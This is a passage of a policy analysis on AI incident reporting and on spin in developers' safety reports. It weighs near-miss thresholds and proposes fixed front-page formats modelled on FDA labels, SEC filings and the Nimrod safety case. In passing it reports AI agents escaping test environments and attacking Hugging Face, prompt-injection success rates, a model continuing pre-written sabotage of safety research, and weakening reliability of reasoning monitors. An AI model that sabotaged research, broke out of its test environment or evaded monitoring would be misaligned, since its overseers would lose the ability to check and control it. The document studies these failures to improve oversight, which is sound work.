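| SB 53 now | No | No | No, according to state officials |
| OpenAI's proposal | Unclear | Probably not, on OpenAI's account | Yes |
| GovAI's proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arnold and Llerena's proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The late May column is the best argument for including near misses. If an official had heard about the escapes at that point, they could have asked OpenAI, more than a month before the attack, what it was doing about them. OpenAI's definition probably wouldn't cover the RubyGems event because the company says its agents collected only public information there, so whether the event counted would still depend on the developer's own account.

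OpenAI's proposal does have one important advantage, which is that it requires monitoring. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. A stricter duty to report would, on its own, strengthen the incentive not to look for problems, and a minimum standard for monitoring would offset that incentive.

### Whether a lower threshold would bury regulators

If near misses count, developers could send as many reports as hospitals do. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a day, and in one of every 10,000 an agent tries to reach something it shouldn't. That makes 36,500 near misses a year. If two analysts each spent fifteen minutes on every report, roughly imitating aviation, the work would take about eleven full-time staff. Reports from six such developers would take about 66. The EU's evaluation unit, which also has other work, has 36 staff,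 according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

Complying with safety rules also costs companies money. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the head of a company that sells AI control systems warns that OpenAI's proposed rules could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that can't afford the staff and monitoring. He accepts that the rules may be needed anyway.

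The objection is strong against a duty to report every event in full, but the duty can be designed differently. Seven hundred agents attacked Hugging Face, and one report could cover all of them. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting developers combine reports and file many of them periodically. In urgent cases, developers could send a brief notice first and the details later. The stapler figures show the danger in combining reports, so each summary should state how many events it covers, and the regulator should publish the totals even if the details stay confidential. Any new kind of event should get its own report.

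The trigger for a notice should also be a fact that an engineer can check, such as whether a model reached a system that its testers hadn't authorised it to use. Whether an incident "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a judgment that the developer shouldn't make. Expert staff at the regulator could then decide which notices to investigate. This would be closer to what happens in aviation.

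Developers would still make some of the first decisions about what to report, because only they see the logs. A regulator could check those decisions by asking each year for a random sample of, say, 200 events that the developer considered too minor to report. If the regulator's analysts thought 30 of them should have been reported, it would know the developer was reading the rule too narrowly, and roughly by how much.

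## How spin appears in model safety reports

An outsider can usually check a claim in a system card only against the rest of the card, whereas a regulator can check an incident report against a log. Comparing parts of the card is often enough to reveal spin, because developers report many unflattering results somewhere in it. The cases below involve OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Anthropic comes up most, partly because its cards are long, so critics can find more in them.

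### The test missing from the summary

In mid-2026 Simula, a Norwegian research centre, reviewed Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that safety got worse in several respects and that Anthropic reported this "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The researchers call this the clearest sign that the card makes the model look better than the evidence shows.

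The card best supports these claims on prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI agent reading it will obey them. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 in three settings and compared it with Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, and Opus 4.8, its best public model until then. The tests measured the share of attacks that succeeded with the safeguards in use at release.

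| Setting | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.41% | 0% | 2.09% |
| Operating a computer | 0.46% | 0.32% | 5.11% |
| Using a web browser | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

In the executive summary, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 scored between the two older models on coding and computer use, and that it got the best result yet on an outside benchmark. The summary leaves out the browser results, the one setting where Mythos 5 did worse than both. Further on, Anthropic calls Fable 5 "our most robust generally-available model", although about one browser attack in 15 got through, compared with one in 200 for Opus 4.8. The outside benchmark was also an odd choice for a summary, because Anthropic explains that its models have been close to the maximum on it for several releases, and warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

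Anthropic responds in the same chapter that it had developed new safeguards that stopped every browser attack in all 129 scenarios, and that it planned to deploy them. It also points out that the attackers in these tests had advantages that real ones typically lack. This is a decent answer, and the summary could have included it in one sentence next to the 6.5%. A procurement officer whose agency wants an assistant that reads web pages could uncover the omission by asking, "On which tests did this model do worse than the one it replaces, and what were both scores?"

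Simula also states that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. The figure comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The testers wrote the first steps of the sabotage themselves, as though the model had already taken them, and watched whether it carried on. Mythos 5 did so 14% of the time, against 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8. When the testers didn't write these first steps, Mythos 5 never sabotaged the research. Simula leaves this condition out, so its claim is also a half-truth, even though it comes from a critic. Its readers will probably imagine a model that sabotages research unprompted.

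Anthropic deserves credit for printing the institute's conclusions at length, including its view that the increase is "noteworthy". Anthropic itself says more mildly that Mythos 5 is "somewhat more vulnerable" to this technique. It doesn't consider the result actively dangerous and leaves it out of the executive summary. The institute is unsure what the result means for real use, but notes that a model could end up partway through bad behaviour in other ways, such as by misjudging what a user wanted and finding out later.

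Anthropic does report the decline on self-harm in its summary, and says that new instructions in its own app "largely dealt with" the problem. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 96% of the time in the app, up from 85% for Opus 4.8. Without those instructions, the figure was 58%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 74% for the older Sonnet 4.6. The margin of error on the 58% is 14 points, so some of the decline could be chance. Other companies that build products on Fable 5 receive it without the app's instructions, so a county health department that buys one of their chatbots might get something much closer to 58% than to 96%, depending on what the supplier has added. The department should ask whether the reported score describes the version it would be using.

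Simula reports comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and similar limitations in Google's cards, though it doesn't identify a specific decline at Google in its summary. It also finds that Anthropic gives more information than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and about test answers that have leaked into training data. Anthropic has, however, stopped disclosing some details about the leaks. So the analysis doesn't show that Anthropic spins more than its rivals.

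### Conclusions with no reason attached

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks developers' safety practices, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, June 2025) that developers usually present some test results and then a conclusion, without explaining how they got from one to the other.

OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, but didn't explain how it had decided that they weren't there yet or what result would have changed its mind. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in this area based on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison, and some open-ended probing that it didn't describe. Anthropic placed Sonnet 4 below its threshold and repeatedly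 observed that it was less capable than Opus 4. But Anthropic thought that Opus 4 might be dangerous, so being less capable doesn't show that Sonnet 4 is safe.

Stein-Perlman concedes that Google's scores on hacking were low enough to suggest that its conclusion was right, but he criticizes Google for not stating its thresholds there.

He also gives real cases in which fuller testing raised a score, as in the virus example. Google gave its model one attempt at each task in a test of AI research and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72. Meta reported weak results on some hacking tests. When other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic's Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it and 0.51 when METR did. Anthropic noted that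 the two scores weren't directly comparable, but Stein-Perlman says it should have explained why. He describes these examples as cherry-picked, because developers publish too little for anyone to study their elicitation systematically.

Anthropic, at least, has improved since then. In the Fable 5 card, it gives the findings behind its conclusion about AI research. Its staff had used Mythos 5 extensively, and the model didn't seem close to replacing them, especially the senior researchers. The company also saw no dramatic, AI-driven acceleration in its own progress. It admits that an older set of research tasks "no longer provides evidence" that the model is below the threshold, because the model now beats the top human standard on all but one of them. By contrast, Stein-Perlman found in 2025 that the company had declared a biology test too easy to rule out danger in one model, then reported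 that its next models were below the threshold without mentioning this.

The reasoning on biology is more open to challenge, which is good. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, used Mythos 5 to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The teams had 16 hours for work that expert graders thought would otherwise take 40 to 95 working days. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist beat all three teams with a plant disease specialist. Anthropic calls the exercise the strongest single piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached the higher biological threshold, which concerns whether a model can stand in for scarce world-class experts. Anthropic still concludes that the model falls short because it is weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors. A biologist could dispute that conclusion, whereas the 2025 reports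 gave outsiders much less to dispute.

A stated reason can still be impossible to check. Outsiders can't observe how well Anthropic's engineers work with a model, and the company withholds some of its measures of acceleration for competitive reasons. An official who can't judge any of this could still ask, "What result would have led you to the opposite conclusion?" Stein-Perlman thinks developers should find this easy to answer. If a developer can't answer it, its tests probably had little influence on the conclusion.

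### Limits that users couldn't see

The safeguard that Mowshowitz described as buried in the Fable 5 card concerned people who use the model to build other advanced AI models. Anthropic worried that Fable 5 would speed up rival developers who might have weaker safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original text. Fable 5 would visibly hand requests about biology or hacking to an older model. When users asked for help with frontier AI development, Anthropic would make the answers less effective by altering the request or adjusting the model itself, and these measures would "not be visible to the user". The company estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

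The disclosure was clearly worded and appeared in a section that starts on page 13 of a card of more than 300 pages. But the executive summary left it out, mentioning only safeguards in "high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity". Anyone who read only the summary would have assumed that a safeguard meant a refusal they could see. Because of the omission, an outside researcher measuring how well Fable 5 could help to build AI models might also have recorded a low score without knowing that Anthropic had lowered it.

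Readers found the passage within a day, and many were furious. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that by 11 June Anthropic had apologised and told the magazine Wired that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company said that people can probe a safeguard they can see, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. It said an invisible one can be narrower, which let it release the model quickly while affecting very few legitimate requests.

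That explains why Anthropic hid the safeguard from users, but not why it left the safeguard out of the summary. The omission might have been deliberate, or the company may not have expected anyone to mind about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic did choose to publish the policy, though. If it hadn't, outsiders would have struggled to discover that about one request in 3,300 got a worse answer. Some developers will respond to the outcry by disclosing less. Officials who want developers to keep disclosing things like this should probably criticize only the placement of the passage and the policy itself.

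Anthropic also listed the change at the front of the revised card. But the rewritten section describes only the new arrangement, so a reader who starts there will learn about the original one only from the list of changes or from a later chapter on the model's welfare. A buyer needs no technical knowledge to ask, "Do you ever change or weaken an answer without telling the user?"

### A promise reread at release

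In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model or model of any kind that it had treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused the company of breaking its own safety framework and therefore SB 53, California's AI safety law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place.

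OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but called the wording "ambiguous". In the safety report it released with GPT-5.3-Codex, the company wrote that the extra safeguards apply only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

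OpenAI disclosed its reading of the clause, but it did so in the same document in which it reported on a model that the stricter reading would have covered. Nobody outside the company could tell from the report whether OpenAI had always understood the clause this way. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI should have settled the wording before the release, and this seems right whichever reading is correct.

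The evidence on autonomy is also thin. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, and it acknowledged having no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In its card, OpenAI describes GPT-5.3-Codex as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". That may fall short of what the company means by long-range autonomy, but an official would want to know what would qualify.

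OpenAI openly states in the card that it has no "definitive evidence" that the model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity, and that it is applying the safeguards anyway. It was less cautious about autonomy, where it resolved the uncertainty in the model's favor. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, the model would have needed the extra safeguards even on OpenAI's own reading.

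California's Attorney General wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and no public outcome seems to have followed. This may be partly because SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify a material change to its framework, but a developer can call the change a clarification and argue that nothing has changed. A state attorney could ask OpenAI where it wrote down its interpretation before testing the model. An internal memo from the previous year would largely settle whether that interpretation had changed.

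### Choices that look like methods

Some of the most important decisions in a safety report look like technical details. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives two examples from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so it sometimes refuses tasks in tests of what it can do. A model that refuses a task might have been able to do it, or might have failed. OpenAI decided to count refusals as successes. Suppose a model is given 100 tasks, completes 40, fails 30 and refuses 30. Its success rate is 70% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 57% if they are left out (40 of the 70 tasks it attempted). If the threshold for extra safeguards is 60%, only the first method triggers them.

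OpenAI chose the cautious method, which makes its model look more dangerous, so this isn't spin. Martino Lena calls the choice defensible and says that OpenAI disclosed it to some extent. She objects that nothing in the card identifies it as a judgment about which mistake would be worse. Another developer could choose the opposite method, describe it in the same neutral way and report 40%. An official comparing the two cards would then think that the second developer's model was much less capable.

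The other example is more worrying. Developers read what a model writes while it reasons, partly to catch it planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept any further decline in monitoring. The disclosure is candid, and the decision may have been right. But written reasoning is one of the main places to look for signs of misalignment, so when it becomes less informative, the claim that the model is well aligned also becomes harder to check.

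No test can determine how much of this loss is acceptable. As Martino Lena argues, better science won't settle such questions, and more experts won't either if they grade against the developer's standards. An official without technical training can ask, "How much worse would the monitoring have had to get before you delayed the release?" The answer would show whether OpenAI had a limit in mind beforehand or set one to match the model's result.

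She proposes that the EU's AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's development where developers have to make judgements of this kind. Each developer would state what it decided at each point and why, without having to decide in any particular way, and the Office could then see which companies were consistently out of line. She thinks that a model's safety profile depends on dozens of these decisions. However, companies would fill a form with dozens of headings with the same generic text they put in their annual reports. The Office could instead require a full explanation only where a different decision would have changed one of the developer's conclusions.

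### When "low" should have been "very low"

In the first two versions of the Fable 5 summary, Anthropic wrote that its overall assessment of alignment risk "remains that risk is low". On 25 June, 16 days after the release, it corrected this to "very low" to match the chapter on that risk. The list of changes records the correction but no change to the chapter's rating, so the mistake was in the summary.

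This was an error rather than spin, because the summary misstated its own chapter's rating and made the model look worse. Readers of the summary alone would have struggled to notice, since "low" is a plausible rating and Anthropic uses it for other risks in the chapters on biology. The only clue was the word "remains", which would have helped only readers who remembered that Anthropic had rated the risk very low in its previous card. Anthropic added to the confusion by also using "low" in its launch announcement to describe how often the model misbehaved in an automated test, which isn't the same as the risk of serious harm.

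In September, in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it now rated the risk of catastrophic harm "as low rather than very low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. This summary is candid, since it gives the old rating, the new one and the reason. But an official who had saved the June summary before it was corrected would have seen "low" in both and might have concluded that the rating hadn't changed.

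The correction also restored only half of the original sentence. In the chapter, Anthropic rates the risk as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". The corrected summary leaves out the comparison with earlier models, though it does mention that releasing Fable 5 to the public created new ways for harm to arise. This choice of emphasis favours the developer, so it comes closer to spin than the mistake did. It is a mild case, and whoever fixed the word may never have thought about the rest of the sentence.

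A regulator can rarely tell from a single discrepancy whether it was deliberate or an honest mistake. It can look at who benefits and at whether the developer corrects the text promptly and openly once someone points out the problem. A run of discrepancies is more informative. Honest mistakes should flatter the developer about as often as they make it look bad, so the chance of nine out of ten flattering it would be about 1%. However, staff are probably quicker to notice mistakes that make their employer look bad, so those that remain in the published report may tend to flatter the developer without anyone intending it.

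The calculation also assumes that the mistakes are independent, but one fault can cause several, as another disclosure in the Fable 5 card shows. Anthropic had run a test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small AI model on computers with different processors, which affected the scores. When it repeated the test on identical machines, seven of the eight models with published scores did better than it had reported, by between 2% and 59%. Its cards had mostly understated this ability for about a year, which would have reassured anyone who relied on them. But Anthropic found and published the fault unprompted, and recent models had passed the human standard on this test even with the lower scores.

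One discrepancy in the card is harder to classify. In the executive summary, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5's capabilities are "on the expected trendline of improvement". In the chapter on risk, it writes that the model's score on a combined index of benchmarks "departs from the historical capability-over-time trend", by about as much as Mythos Preview's did. Both statements could be true if the summary's trendline is a newer one that includes Mythos Preview. Or one of them may be a slip, like "low", which Anthropic didn't notice when it corrected the summary on 25 June. Someone who read only the summary wouldn't learn that Anthropic's two most capable models had both left the old trend. An official could ask Anthropic which trendline the summary refers to, and Anthropic could probably answer in one sentence.

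## A structure that puts the main finding first

Anthropic was able to leave the browser attacks out of its June summary because nobody had told it what a summary must contain. A regulator could prevent such omissions by prescribing the report's format. If the first page had a field for tests on which the new model did worse than the previous one, Anthropic would have had to report that the success rate of browser attacks had risen from 2.0% on the previous model to 6.5% on Mythos 5, leave the field conspicuously blank, or lie. A prescribed format can't make developers run better tests, but it gives them less room to spin the results through emphasis and order.

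Four devices put a report's main finding first. A front page is a short summary with fixed fields, written to help the recipient make a decision. A fixed order stops the developer from moving bad news to the back. A claim table lists each safety claim with its evidence, its weaknesses and who checked it. A change list shows what has changed since earlier reports, including tests the developer has dropped and thresholds it has reworded. Other fields have tried all four, with mixed results.

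### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling in the air and ignited on a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, a document that argues from evidence that a system is acceptably safe, had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

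The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the fire hazard was both. At handover meetings in 2004 BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job, and Haddon-Cave concluded that the company deliberately didn't disclose how much work remained. The Ministry of Defence team failed to read the reports carefully and later rated the fire hazard "tolerable". The independent adviser, QinetiQ, signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

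One line on the front page saying that 40% of the hazards were still open would have made that far harder. It might not have been enough, because nearly everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe.

In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases were padded for "thud factor" and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. He had recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would start from the risks rather than assuming safety. In his view, each aircraft should have one case, backed by a single register of risks, and cases should be succinct, accessible, easy to understand, proportionate, light on documents and "home-grown".

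Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces or their regulator to write the safety case, with help from the crews, instead of paying the manufacturer to do it. This is hard to apply to AI because no AI regulator has the staff and the developer holds the evidence. But a regulator could design the first page of the report and make the developer fill it in.

### Half a page on a drug label

The FDA has done roughly this with prescription drugs since its 2006 rule, *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling*. Labels in the new format open with a section called Highlights, which the FDA limits to half a page, not counting any boxed warning. *Pharmaceutical Labeling in the US*, a guide from the professional society RAPS, lists the required fields with the boxed warning and recent major changes ahead of what the drug is for. A company therefore can't put the benefits before the danger.

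When space is short, people argue harder over what to include. In *Essentials of Healthcare Product Labeling*, RAPS describes internal discussions about the Highlights section of drug labels as "lengthy, iterative, and passionate". The FDA has to approve the result, a check that system card summaries lack.

Highlights did little to discipline the rest of the label, since Duke's team found three years later that the lists of side effects had grown more complex. There is also a gap in the form. None of the required fields is for how well the drug works, which was the very information that made the drug facts box so effective in trials. So a front page is only as good as its fields. For a safety report, they might include these:

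| Field | What the developer can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Highest score after the fullest testing, beside the threshold | Quote an earlier, lower score |
| Tests on which the model did worse than its predecessor, with both scores | Mention only improvements |
| Risks not tested, or not fully assessed | Pass over the gaps |
| Conclusions that outsiders checked, and where they disagreed | Refer vaguely to "external testing" |
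| Results or events that would reverse the decision to release | Decide afterwards what counts as bad news |
| Anything important that fits no other field | Blame the form for an omission |

If the page were limited to 400 words, an official could read it in two minutes and spend the rest of her half-hour on whatever worried her. A procurement officer's version would need an extra field for the uses the developer had tested, and an emergency official's version would need one for who would notice a problem first. The regulator should check that the people who will use each version understand it, using the kind of comprehension test the FDA recommends for medicines.

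### An order that the developer can't change

American securities law offers a less encouraging precedent. The SEC tried to shorten the risk sections of company filings in its *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020). Under the amended text, which the National Law Review reproduces, a company whose risk section exceeds 15 pages must put a bulleted summary of no more than two pages near the front. The rule discourages listing generic risks that could apply to any company. Companies that include them anyway must put them at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors".

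The sections got longer after the change. They had averaged 12 pages at large companies before it, according to *Form 10-K Risk Factor Disclosure Benchmarking* (Morrison, 2023). *Risk Factor Length Still Not Decreasing but Holding Stable* (2023) reports an average of 13.5 pages by the third year. *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility* (Kingsley and Jaconi, 2026), which examined 427 companies in the S&P 500, found an average of 14.3 by the fifth. Some of the growth may reflect greater risks in the world, such as wars and tariffs.

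Only about 28% of the companies included a summary in the fifth year, and most of the rest didn't have to because their sections were 15 pages or shorter. The law firm Perkins Coie had predicted some companies would cut generic risks to stay within the limit, which would at least have been a benefit. A safety regulator should probably require a front page on every report, however short, because a developer can hide a bad result in ten pages.

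The rule on order has a worse flaw. When a company decides which of its risks are generic, it can put a real risk at the back of the section and still comply. Nearly a third of the companies used the "general" heading, and the risks they most often put under it included cybersecurity, litigation and weaknesses in financial controls. Any of these may be generic, but Unisys described its cyber risk as hypothetical after hackers had taken gigabytes of its data.

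The order should therefore depend on something the developer can't easily reinterpret. Numerical results could be ordered by where they fall relative to the threshold, starting with the worst. In the earlier example of ten tests, the 74 would come first, then the 69, the 68 and the seven low scores. This order could make a fairly safe model look alarming, so the developer should also state how many tests reached the threshold, as in "one of ten". Many AI thresholds are written as descriptions without numbers. For those, the regulator could set the order of subjects and require the least favourable finding first under each.

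### Evidence next to each claim

Even a well-ordered summary may not help if readers can't connect it to the evidence. Durney, Smith and Wynes (2021), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested the SEC's summary and their own idea of linking each risk to the lines in the company's accounts that it might affect. According to the American Accounting Association's summary of the study, 100 retail investors each spent about 19.5 minutes on a modified annual report. The SEC-style summary made no measurable difference to how risky they thought the company was, but the links raised their estimates where the facts justified it. The links had no significant effect on 92 professional investors, perhaps because professionals already make these connections. Most recipients of safety reports are closer to the retail investors than to the professionals.

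A claim table makes the same kind of connection on paper. These rows continue the virus example, with invented details:

| Claim | Evidence | Main weakness | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't replace a virus specialist at the bench | Scored 74 on written questions; threshold 70 | No laboratory trial | Nobody outside the company |
| Filters stop nearly all dangerous requests | 12 of 2,000 test requests got through | All requests were in English | An outside firm, over two weeks |
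| Staff would notice and ban a persistent misuser | None | Never tested | Nobody |

A developer could base the conclusion "risk is very low" on all three claims, and in ordinary prose the third would sound about as solid as the second.

Medical researchers have a well-developed version of this structure. Under GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, reviewers write a summary-of-findings table that covers up to seven important outcomes, one per row. Each row gives the expected result with and without the treatment, the number of patients studied, and a rating of certainty from high to very low. Reviewers lower the rating for stated reasons, such as small studies or studies that measured a stand-in for what patients care about. An important outcome can have a row even if nobody has studied it, so readers can see that the evidence is missing.

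GRADE depends on reviewers who usually have no stake in the treatment. A developer that rated its own certainty would have an incentive to overrate it, so the column showing who checked each claim matters more than any rating would.

Layout can make a weakness seem less serious. In another study, summarised by the American Accounting Association, non-professional investors judged a weakness in a company's financial controls less harshly when the company presented it prominently, for example in bullet points, and broke it down into its separate deficiencies. They also trusted the managers more. A developer could get the same benefit by splitting one serious failure across eight rows. The regulator should require a single row for each conclusion that states the most serious weakness.

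Haddon-Cave gives a similar warning about the diagrams that safety engineers use to connect claims with evidence. He had seen some that were yards long, and he cites the view of Tim Kelly, a specialist at the University of York, that colourful, complicated diagrams can dazzle people into overconfidence. British regulators still kept the underlying structure. The Military Aviation Authority's manual on aircraft safety cases, *MASSC*, and the nuclear regulator ONR's guide for inspectors both explain how to link claims, arguments and evidence, and warn readers about Nimrod.

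Experts disagree about how well safety cases work for regulators. Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies that found little evidence that safety cases are effective for oversight. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, objects that one prominent critique relied too heavily on Nimrod and that North Sea data don't support the critique.

### Judgement calls that developers would have to declare

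The developer still decides which claims get a row. Martino Lena's proposal for a public list of judgement calls addresses this. The AI Office would own the list, and developers would have to show where their decisions fall on it. The list could follow the stages already in the EU's code, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Lena thinks the Office could write a first version from public documents without waiting for developers to cooperate.

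One of her examples is a corporate decision that no test result would reveal. Anthropic didn't give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and a few days later its chief executive committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Anthropic may have made either decision in good faith, she writes, but regulators shouldn't have to depend on a company's good faith. A standard list of questions for every developer would include "Who could test the model before release, and whom did you turn down?"

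Developers could still answer with vague text. To make this difficult, the Office could ask for a second figure whenever a number depends on a judgement, showing what the number would be under the other choice. For example, a developer that counts refusals as failures and reports 40% would have to add that the figure is 70% if refusals count as successes.

### What changed since the last report

Cohen and colleagues found that investors missed new warnings in annual reports because old text surrounded them. The FDA's label format addresses this problem. According to RAPS, if a company has substantially revised any of five key sections of the label in the past 12 months, Highlights must name the section and give the month and year of the change. A vertical line in the margin of the full label marks the new text. After a year, the FDA requires the company to remove the entry from Highlights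 at the next reprinting, which keeps the list short.

The five sections include boxed warnings and dosage but not the general list of adverse reactions, so a company can add a side effect to that list without announcing it on the first page. A safety report should announce on its first page any changes to at least its tests, thresholds, safeguards and overall risk ratings.

Public companies have a weaker duty. They must report material changes to their risks every quarter, but they decide what is material. Kingsley and Jaconi looked at the first quarterly reports that their 427 companies filed after 2 April 2025, while American trade policy was changing quickly. Of these companies, 333 reported no change. It is hard to believe that nothing material had happened to more than three-quarters of America's largest firms, though some may have covered the new tariffs in a recent annual report. The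 SEC discourages unnecessary repetition, but 30 of the 94 companies that did report changes reprinted the whole risk section. Each had amended between six and 44 risks, and investors had to find the changes themselves.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires a change log, with a version number and date, whenever a developer updates a Model Report. A separate log covers the developer's safety framework, which sets out thresholds. But a new model usually gets a new report, and the code doesn't require a list of the tests dropped since the previous model's report. A developer could drop a test on which its models were getting worse, and neither log would show it.

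A better list would cover every report from the past 12 months, as the FDA's does. Anthropic published four system cards between June and September. If the fourth listed only what had changed since the third, an official who had read only the first would miss the changes made in the second and third. The developer should give the old and new wording of any threshold side by side. It should also declare any new interpretation of unchanged wording, which was the issue with GPT-5.3-Codex, because comparing the texts wouldn't reveal it.

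### What the law now says about form

The European code requires nearly everything a good front page would contain. Developers must give the AI Office all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and explain how testers elicited them. They must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, and state the conditions under which their justification would fail. But the measures on Model Reports don't set an order or length limit or require an opening summary, so a developer could comply with all of them and still put the main finding deep in the report.

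The code allows one short report. If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim one immediately. The interim report must contain the justification for going ahead, how the company made the decision, and any material changes in the wider risk landscape, but it needn't contain the test results. The Office therefore gets mostly the developer's argument at first, and the model may have been on sale for three weeks by the time the evidence arrives. Requiring the interim report to include the highest scores and their thresholds would fix much of this, and the next revision of the code would be an obvious place to add that requirement.

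California's SB 53 specifies fields only for simple facts such as the release date. It lets developers decide how to structure their summaries of catastrophic risk, where they are most tempted to spin the findings.

### Boilerplate, new risks and readers who stop early

Lawyers could turn any of these devices into boilerplate. SEC chairman Paul Atkins has called risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers" because companies list every generic hazard to protect themselves in court, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). Generic text is also worse for readers. *The effect of boilerplate language on nonprofessional investors' judgments* (Arikan, 2021) reports an experiment in which people who read a generic risk disclosure at first reacted less strongly to it than people who read a specific one.

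The SEC's experience suggests that headings don't prevent this. Companies used an average of five headings in every year of the study, often as bland as "business" or "operations". But the SEC asked for prose, and a field that accepts only a score, a date, a name or "not tested" leaves a lawyer much less room to choose the wording.

Lawyers will still worry about what the front page leaves out. Managed Healthcare Executive reported that drug companies objected to Highlights because they feared lawsuits from patients harmed by a side effect "hidden" in the full label. Atkins wants to shield companies from some litigation over risk factors in return for shorter risk factor sections. Safety reports could use a narrow version that protects a developer that fills in every field accurately from claims that its front page was incomplete. The protection shouldn't cover the field for anything else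 important, which would need its own word limit to stop lawyers from putting everything there.

That catch-all field also partly answers a more serious objection, that a form designed around known risks will have no place for new ones. Few people drawing up a form in 2024 would have included a field for models that break into other companies while being tested. The Nimrod case suggests looking for such risks among the hazards a developer has listed but not classified, because the one that probably destroyed the aircraft was already on BAE's list in that state. A regulator that asks for a count of unclassified and unfinished items will sometimes learn of a danger before anyone has a name for it. It won't learn of dangers the developer hasn't noticed, but a 300-page report without a form wouldn't reveal those either.

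Finally, a good summary may encourage people to read nothing else. The FDA makes companies state in Highlights that it doesn't include everything needed to use the drug safely, though there is little reason to think many doctors read the full label because of a standard disclaimer. Very few of the investors who received a fund's summary prospectus asked for the long version. But QinetiQ's staff had no summary, and they still signed off the Nimrod safety case without opening it. If officials stop early whatever the format, the worst result has to be on the page where they stop. Each field should also give the page number of its evidence, since in Durney's experiment the links, not the summary, changed what ordinary investors thought.

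## Standard metrics that allow comparison

Officials can use a front page to locate a developer's highest score, but they can't compare it with another developer's if the two companies measured different things. In 2025 OpenAI gave its o3 model the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix laboratory work that has gone wrong. The model scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to pick every correct answer instead of one. This time o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

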